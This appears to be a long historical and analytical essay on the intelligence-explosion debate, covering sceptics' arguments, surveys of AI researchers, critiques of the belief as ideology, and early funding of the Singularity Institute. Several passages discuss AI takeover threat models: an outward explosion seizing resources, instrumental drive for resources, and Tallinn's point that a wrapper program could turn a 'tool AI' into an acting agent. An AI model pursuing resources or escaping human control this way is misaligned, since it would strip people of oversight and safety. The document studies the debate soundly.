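Many of the best-known sceptics argued that an intelligence explosion was too distant to deserve attention, not that it was impossible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014), called it a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the enormous task of building a machine with its own intentions. Ng made the same point when he compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

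One of Russell's replies, in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), was that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that would make it possible. The episode shows that a leading expert can be completely wrong to think a technology is far away, but not that experts usually err in that direction. Good's guess that ultraintelligence would arrive in 1978 is one of many examples of the opposite mistake.

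Russell also asked how people would react to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He argued that nobody would suggest waiting until the ships were in orbit. He replied to Ng that a better comparison was a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

These are better arguments than the one about Rutherford because they do not depend on guessing a date. A distant danger deserves work now if the work will take a long time and people are already building the thing that causes it. Brooks could still reply that early work is often wasted because nobody knows what the eventual machines will be like, a problem that affected MIRI's own research.

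Russell, however, worried mainly that a capable system would give its users exactly what they asked for, which might not be what they wanted, and that its designers could easily leave something people care about out of its goal. An AI could have this fault whether it became capable in a week or over forty years.

### Whether intelligence can explode

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, attacked the idea itself in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always depends on its surroundings, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, a society, and the books and tools that earlier people left behind. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. Many influential scientists had IQs no higher than those of countless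 people with ordinary careers, so he concluded that, above a certain level, a lack of brainpower is not what holds people back. He expected that an AI with a better brain would soon run into the limits of everything else it depended on.

Chollet also argued that recursive self-improvement is already happening and has not caused an explosion. His example was science, which produces better instruments and methods that scientists then use to do more science. The number of scientists and their spending had grown exponentially, but he judged that progress had been roughly linear. As a field grows, the remaining discoveries get harder, researchers find it harder to keep up with one another, and students take longer to reach the frontier.

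For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 20 years and the rate of discovery stays the same, then after a century there are 32 times as many researchers, each contributing one thirty-second as much as a researcher did at the start. Under these assumptions, a self-improving system can put all its gains back into research and still only improve at a constant rate.

The argument about surroundings, like Benthall's, counts mainly against a program that thinks in isolation. An AI might already have the accumulated knowledge of civilisation, access to laboratories and millions of copies of itself to divide the work. The argument from science is harder to answer. Its premise depends on how one measures discoveries, as Ord's point about chess ratings suggests, but most people who have looked at particular fields agree that research gets harder. The implication for AI is less clear,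 because if a steadily growing research force produces steady progress, one that suddenly grows much faster could produce faster progress for a while. Whether that would be enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the difficulty rises, which researchers have since tried to measure.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had asked what exactly was supposed to explode. He agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper. He thought that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be people choosing not to have one, though he didn't consider that very likely.

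Hutter distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If the computer becomes a thousand times faster and everything in that world speeds up together, the inhabitants think faster, but their clocks run faster too. They therefore notice no change, and they make the same discoveries in the same order.

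Outsiders would at first see the programs speed up and perhaps become more intelligent. They could record the programs and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might not recognise what they saw as intelligence, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. So Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the insiders nor the outsiders experience one.

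The puzzle shows that speed and intelligence are different quantities, so an argument for an explosion in one is not an argument for an explosion in the other. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which the doublings come faster and faster, is about speed. People could still be in danger without understanding what was happening. Hutter himself distinguished an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. In an outward explosion, people would have to compete with the programs for resources and would probably lose, and they would know something had gone wrong without having to measure the programs' intelligence.

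### What the surveys found

Individual critics and believers tell us little about the profession as a whole, but researchers had occasionally polled it before 2009. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 per cent of those voting thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would.

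In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe these earlier results and add their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty. They put these questions to people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

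| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
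| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The groups roughly agreed about when high-level AI would arrive but not about what would follow. The AGI conferences, which attracted people committed to building general AI, supplied 42 per cent of the answers and did much to raise the overall figure for superintelligence within thirty years to 75 per cent. Among the most cited authors, the median was only 50 per cent. Nearly half of the AGI group expected whole brain emulation to contribute a lot to high-level AI, as Hanson did, while none of the most cited authors did. Two-thirds of all the answers came from people who had attended conferences Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, so the charge that believers had too much weight in the total is fair.

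Sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, declined because he thought that even asking such questions was biased and a waste of time. To check whether sceptics were underrepresented, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Three did, and their dates were not generally later than the others'. Three people are far too few to rule out the bias, especially since they were the ones who could be persuaded to answer.

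Etzioni thought the survey was a poor guide to what leading researchers believed, so he polled the elected fellows of the AAAI in 2016. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, but he had not asked about threats. Most of his respondents could also have agreed with the most cited authors in the earlier survey, whose median date for high-level AI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, was 2050, well over 25 years away.

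The most useful evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, because it repeatedly asked researchers the same questions, including direct ones about an intelligence explosion. It surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

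The median answer was "41–60%" in 2016 (232 respondents), 2022 (386) and 2023 (299), so the typical researcher thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong. That is far from both the "overall skepticism" of 2009 and conviction. People with no firm opinion tend to choose the middle of a scale, and the median could have moved by almost 20 percentage points without leaving the 41–60% range.

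Respondents were more cautious about a fast takeoff. In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence meant machines that could do every task, including AI research, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would be explosive two years after such machines arrived, and an 80 per cent chance that it would be within thirty years. In 2023, the median chance given to AI vastly better than humans was 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after thirty. The answers in the surveys by Grace and colleagues are much closer to those of Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors than to the AGI group's 90 per cent, which is further evidence that the AGI group was unusual.

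Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date by which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Their answers about what would happen afterwards hardly changed. Rapid progress persuaded them that powerful AI was closer, as it had persuaded Selman's colleagues by 2015, but they didn't treat that progress as evidence for the feedback loop.

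One block of questions asked about Russell's argument that AI gives people exactly what they ask for. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on than the others.

These surveys have weaknesses too. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and about one in nine of those got the question about the explosion argument. Most kinds of researcher responded at similar rates, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more willing to answer. The wording of questions also affected the results. The date for even odds was 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation. A 69-year gap over what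 looks like the same event is a reason not to put much weight on any single number. Katja Grace, who led the surveys and had earlier run the online reading group on Bostrom's book, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated the method because they misunderstood it, partly because AI Impacts had described it too briefly.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says the date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence is now 2042. The median chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Portfolio gives no new figure for the intelligence explosion. The response rate fell to 10 per cent, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented,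 because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

A much smaller poll asked about self-improvement in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. About 26 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help, 21 per cent expected this within two years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. Roughly 30 per cent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents. The question was about whether recursive self-improvement exists, and people can believe that it does without expecting it to accelerate.

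### Company researchers and academics

Surveys reveal little about why people hold their opinions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 to learn the reasons for their views. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and from nonprofits.

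Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Many also feared that laws and institutions would fall behind. Most expected progress to start with better coding tools. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Interviewees could agree about the risk without being confident that an explosion would happen. In sixteen of the interviews, people doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, so it is hard to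 train a machine to produce one. A researcher at a leading company thought the change would be gradual, and objected to the idea that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement to work one day.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

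Company researchers and academics both offered explanations for their disagreement. Company researchers said they had watched objections fail year after year, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that someone who talks about the idea risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company staff acknowledged that people who believe in an intelligence explosion are more likely to join. All of these explanations could be true. People who work at a company have better information about the newest systems, but also a financial interest in their success.

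The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be applied to the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86 per cent did not take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, but these methods were still unlikely to reach people who had never thought about the subject. One academic in the study doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Only one person read the transcripts for common themes, and Claude, a language model made by one of the companies in the study, sorted the participants' positions into categories.

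A September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is the strongest sign of how far opinion has moved among prominent researchers. They conclude that the early evidence is mixed but suggests an explosion could happen. They define an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which avoids Hutter's puzzle because anyone can observe it by measuring progress against calendar time. They treat the growing difficulty of research, Chollet's main objection, as one of four forces that could slow or stop the process.

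The 22 authors chose to sign this conclusion, and several work for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are not a representative sample of the field. But they include Hinton and Bengio, ten years after Krueger heard both play down the danger. They also include Sheila McIlraith and Eric Horvitz, who sat on the 2008–09 panel that suggested telling the public an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but who now, like their co-authors, want governments to prepare for one.

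## The view that the belief is an ideology or a substitute religion

Unlike Chollet and Hutter, who asked what a self-improving machine could do, other critics have asked why people came to believe in an intelligence explosion. They have looked for explanations in religion, politics and the habits of a small community. Most of them are social scientists or scholars of religion, and they spend little time on whether Good's argument is correct.

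### An end time without God

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Moravec and Kurzweil, with the apocalyptic writings of early Jews and Christians. Those early believers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to overthrow their oppressors, make a perfect new world and raise the righteous in purified bodies. The books about AI similarly promised that people would escape their bodies by copying their minds into computers, but evolution or advancing technology, rather than God, would bring this about.

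Kurzweil best fits the description of the belief as a substitute religion. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote him as calling the singularity our "destiny" and predicting that intelligence will spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The young Yudkowsky fits too, since he called reaching the singularity the "Interim Meaning of Life" and expected a superintelligence to work out what was right. The description fits Solomonoff and Hanson less well. Solomonoff derived infinite growth from two equations but said they would break down before growth became infinite. Hanson forecast faster growth and possibly falling wages, which does not resemble a promise of heaven.

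The anthropologist Beth Singler observed believers in person and online. She took part in a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, where 50 or 60 people, mostly young men, discussed how technology could end suffering. One speaker wanted to alter people to be happier from birth. Attendees talked about Earth as disposable, because a changed humanity would live among the stars. Singler also read LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, but rarely posted. She treated the conference as an example of hope and the forum as one of despair, because its users feared that machines would dominate humanity. The older apocalypses combined hope and despair, because a better world followed the destruction of this one.

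Singler also compared an idea from LessWrong, "Roko's basilisk", with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because so much is at stake if he exists. The basilisk is an otherwise benevolent superintelligence that might punish people who had not helped to create it. This punishment resembles hell, but one user's thought experiment is weak evidence of what other users believed. Singler's fieldwork is good evidence of what people said in two places, but it doesn't show how common those attitudes were among AI researchers or philosophers.

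The comparison with religion also overlooks how the fear of extinction differs from Christian millenarianism. Palladium's 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas modern predictions usually have technology destroying civilisation. The essay dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when people reasoned that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. Similar fears followed about nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, but civilisation has not ended.

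That record of failed predictions is a reason to be suspicious of the next one, but a weaker reason than it seems. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, and some warnings led people to act, as when the major powers agreed to limit their warships in the 1920s. The essay itself concedes that people should judge each prediction by its own reasoning, separately from the pattern.

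### Seven movements and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of the charge that the belief is an ideology. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists are transhumanists who also aim to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Longtermists hold that our actions' effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

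Gebru and Torres wrote the paper to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They traced the values behind that goal to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argued that the later movements continued the eugenic project through technology and kept the early eugenicists' idea of intelligence as something IQ measures.

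Torres spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety before turning against them. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Torres about the paper. Torres said that profit explains what most companies do but is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. In Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because they had encountered the idea of superintelligence in this movement. Without its ideologies, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now."

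The connections between people are well documented. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both Extropians, and Legg was commenting on Yudkowsky's essays in 2008. Torres infers from such connections that nobody would be pursuing AGI if these movements had not existed. That is hard to believe, because Good and Solomonoff wrote about machines with human abilities or better before there was an organised transhumanist movement of this kind. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the fear of such machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of "the dominance of the machine". Ideas this old could have reached AI companies in many ways.

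The link to eugenics is also weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because it does not show that any step in Good's argument is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, a statistical method that scientists still use because it works. But the ugly history is a good reason to examine what people mean by "intelligence" and whose lives they want to improve.

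A critic who explains a belief by its origins can easily neglect what the believer wrote. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains that Bostrom never explained how superintelligence would emerge, although much of Bostrom's book compares possible routes to it. Grba also sees no reason why software would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argued that control over resources would be useful as a means to almost any purpose an AI might have.

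The origin of a belief matters when people ask others to trust them. If someone believes in an intelligence explosion because all their friends do, and would believe in it whether or not it was likely, their confidence gives nobody else a reason to believe in it. The same is true of a sceptic whose colleagues would laugh at the idea, or an investor who would lose money if governments took it seriously. Each of them may still have a good argument, which other people can check for themselves.

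In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the most detailed reply to Torres, Brennan agrees that the TESCREAL label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to two American political parties that disagree about almost everything but both believe citizens should vote.

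Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Globaia, an organisation that published notes on Gebru and Torres's paper, similarly says that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Torres has also called the bundle a secular religion in which people build heaven themselves. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

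Torres objects on moral grounds that longtermists regard the loss of trillions of possible future people as much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Brennan replies that people who fear AI generally expect it within this century, so they don't need to appeal to tiny risks or distant generations. Brennan thinks the disagreement is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

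Fear of AI doesn't depend on longtermism if the risk is large. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll among people now alive is 8,000, and many other problems would look more urgent. A person who thinks the risk is that small may need longtermism to justify working on it. Someone who also counts ten trillion future lives would get an expected toll of about ten million and might still put AI first.

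### From transhumanism to philanthropy

In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, made a narrower claim about how these ideas became respectable. Gleiberman called effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and cited the movements' own documents as evidence.

In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes wrote a strategy paper urging the movement to abandon its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". He advised transhumanists to win more public support by backing government action to make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. That year the Singularity Institute told donors that the singularity was the most effective known way to turn money into the greatest good for the greatest number. Effective altruists later made the same kind of comparison between charities. Gleiberman also saw a strong resemblance between the early Extropians'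 goals and the projects that a fund led by two founders of effective altruism promoted in 2022.

These documents show that some transhumanists wanted a new image and that their ideas reached effective altruism. Gleiberman also argues that the concern with safety worked as "inoculation", meaning that people admit a project's dangers in advance to protect it. The dates count against this as an explanation of Yudkowsky's views, since he published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, before Hughes's advice. MIRI also now calls for a halt, which would be an odd request from anyone trying to protect the project of building superintelligence. The charge is more plausible against people who warn about superintelligence while running companies that try to build it, though they may sincerely believe that someone more careless would otherwise build it first.

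*Astronomical Waste*, a paper Bostrom published in 2003, is central to Gleiberman's account. Bostrom calculated that colonising our supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would make room for more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that utilitarians should put preventing extinction first, although the calculation seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. To Gleiberman, these two aims seem to conflict, and the turn to safety looks strategic.

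Anyone who accepts Bostrom's moral premises should care far more about safety than speed, and arithmetic is enough to explain why, without any hidden motive. Suppose that a future civilisation would last a billion years. Starting it ten years sooner would add only ten years, while raising the chance that it ever exists by one percentage point would be worth ten million. The premises are open to dispute. Many people don't think that a life which never begins is a loss to anyone, and Gleiberman is right that this way of counting reached AI safety from transhumanist philosophy.

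Gleiberman also writes that people replaced "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" to distance themselves from the movement's fringe. That may be true of some of them, but "intelligence explosion" was Good's phrase, and Bostrom avoided "singularity" because it was ambiguous.

### A community that makes its own knowledge

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of making knowledge. They examined four sites where it produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers on AI safety, and prize competitions.

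The researchers introduced the process with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading research that other members have posted. The student has then found the problem, the career and the evidence through the same network. In a summary published by Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they worked, the researchers argued that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations give the community a lasting influence on debate about AI.

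Ahmed told Hendrix that the group began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money into the field. She had noticed that some computer scientists accepted grants without examining the ideas behind them. She also kept meeting people who wore effective-altruist merchandise and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Those remarks support her view that social ties help the ideas spread. They also show that people could belong without accepting the whole ideology, as Brennan argued against Torres.

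The study describes the AI-safety community but leaves the most contentious questions open. Most research fields have shared values, and many also have forums, career advice and prizes. Ahmed and her colleagues would have had to compare AI safety with another field to show that it is unusually closed, and they chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. The study also describes how the community produces forecasts, but this does not show whether those forecasts are accurate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* presents working outside universities as a trade-off in which researchers got rid of academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

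The critical papers by Ahmed's group and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work, an unusual arrangement. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers elsewhere had found the papers too negative or too sweeping about a community. He took this as pressure not to criticise powerful people. He may have been right, but authors who share a viewpoint are also less likely to notice weaknesses in one another's arguments.

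*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, draws on both papers. Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. The share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, but only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They connect this neglect to the field's roots in eugenics.

The method can't establish that connection. Each paper was assigned to a single category based on its main focus, and the definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore almost always have counted as ethics, regardless of who wrote it or why. The count does show that the field was narrow. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) similarly argue that defining AI safety as any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, the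 simplest definition, is in tension with how people in the field talk about it. A field's history can explain why its members study some dangers and ignore others, even if the dangers they study are real.

### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini, who did not set out to discredit anyone, divided the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

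Fisher and Severini think the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much history a forecast should cover, and whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. Progress stagnates if obstacles grow faster than innovations, stays steady if they grow equally fast, and leads to a singularity if innovations grow faster. They think none of these questions is open to scientific proof, so computer scientists have no special authority on them.

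Extrapolating from curves has misled both camps. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a skeptic who argued that growth usually levels off, fitted a curve of that kind to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising, though Modis had not offered his number as a firm scientific prediction.

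Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about when superintelligence would come and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini think this method hid the influence of singularitarian ideas and made it look scientific, because many of the experts had likely absorbed those ideas. They offer no direct evidence of what the respondents had read or believed.

Müller and Bostrom's results allow a rough test of Fisher and Severini's suspicion. People at the AGI conferences, where such ideas were common, expected high-level AI at about the same time as the most cited authors did, but were far more confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. The suspicion is therefore a weak objection to Bostrom's date for human-level AI, but a considerable one to survey evidence for what would come after it.

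Fisher and Severini also overstate what a believer has to assume when they write that anyone who expects AGI must think technology will keep advancing exponentially. Engineers could build AGI while progress in most other fields was slowing down. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI, and Good didn't mention a trend in his argument. Evidence can also bear on the question about obstacles, as Fisher and Severini implicitly accept when they cite economists' measurements of falling research productivity.

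Fisher and Severini end by arguing that companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to try to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They didn't measure this effect, but Torres's story about DeepMind is one instance of it, and records of who founded and funded the first AI companies can help test it.

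## How far the belief brought in people, money and organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted to start an intelligence explosion and make it go well, so their belief in one was an explicit reason for creating the institute.

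The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom started at Oxford in 2005, had a wider brief. Its first funding came from James Martin, a wealthy computing writer and consultant who was paying for a new school at the university to study the century's largest problems. Bostrom's researchers worked on human enhancement and all kinds of catastrophic risks. Bostrom was interested in superintelligence, but Martin's funding was not specifically for that.

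The Singularity Institute found its audience through conferences and essays. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 and another every year until 2012. Kurzweil was a leading speaker, so people who came heard at least as much about accelerating technology as about Friendly AI. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved the essays on reasoning that he had written for *Overcoming Bias* to a new forum, LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, later explained that it had spent more effort on building a movement than on research because it lacked the money and people for a Friendly AI team. He said such a team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. He listed Chalmers among the people the Summit had brought in.

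Many people who joined the community did not consider AI the greatest risk. In LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers, more people chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. The site's essays were mostly about how to think, and a reader could enjoy them for years without accepting Yudkowsky's view of the future.

### Thiel and Tallinn

The institute's best-known donors in these years were Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Thiel gave it more than a million dollars but probably did not share its beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, watched Thiel speak at the Summits and thought he disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by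 default. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel might be giving because he liked the Summit or ambitious technology. Thiel appears to have stopped donating to AI safety after 2015.

Tallinn's reasons are much clearer, because he explained them at length in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the record of a phone call and the weeks of emails that followed. He said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and gave a similar figure for a hard takeoff this century, meaning one too fast for people to react. He thought it obvious that intelligence was "highly explosive", given what human intelligence had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would look for a cure even if it was not the ideal time to find one.

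Karnofsky replied that working on the problem so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. He expected people working with computers to surpass human ability in any field, including the study of intelligence, before computers did so alone. He thought such teams would soon redo everything the institute had done, with better tools. Tallinn agreed that this was possible but still thought the chance of a hard takeoff was too high to ignore.

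Belief in an intelligence explosion directly led Tallinn to give money, and it kept him giving. He helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and by 2021 he was giving away $15–20 million a year, much of it for AI safety.

### A donor who said no

GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should support the institute. Karnofsky wrote in a blog post (GiveWell, 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a good place to give. Two years later he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a LessWrong post that made three objections to the institute's argument and listed a larger number of complaints about its performance.

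Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AGI was friendly, that a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked it, and that the institute then switched the AGI on. Even then, he put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. Cryptographers had been proving their systems secure for decades and still found that a proof was wrong, or that it proved the wrong thing. The institute would be making the world's largest bet on a complicated theory that nobody had tested. Muehlhauser did not dispute that friendliness was extremely hard, but replied that, unless there was a safer approach, this showed only that the research could reduce the risk by a limited amount.

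Karnofsky thought that an AGI could instead be what he called a "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, calculates many possible routes, scores them and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A tool AI works out from a fixed set of data which action would best achieve a goal, then describes that action and its likely results. An "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can always choose to have the program report instead of act. He thought that an AGI that only reported could help people study friendliness and would have no reason to deceive them. He complained that the institute simply assumed that an AGI would be an agent.

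Tallinn had already argued that such a tool would not stay a tool for long. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the next action and carried it out. His example was a program that queries which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. If several groups had tools of similar power, each would also lose time whenever a person had to read the answer before the machine could continue. Karnofsky agreed that a greedy owner could use the tool to take over the world, but said such a person was unlikely to consult research on friendliness.

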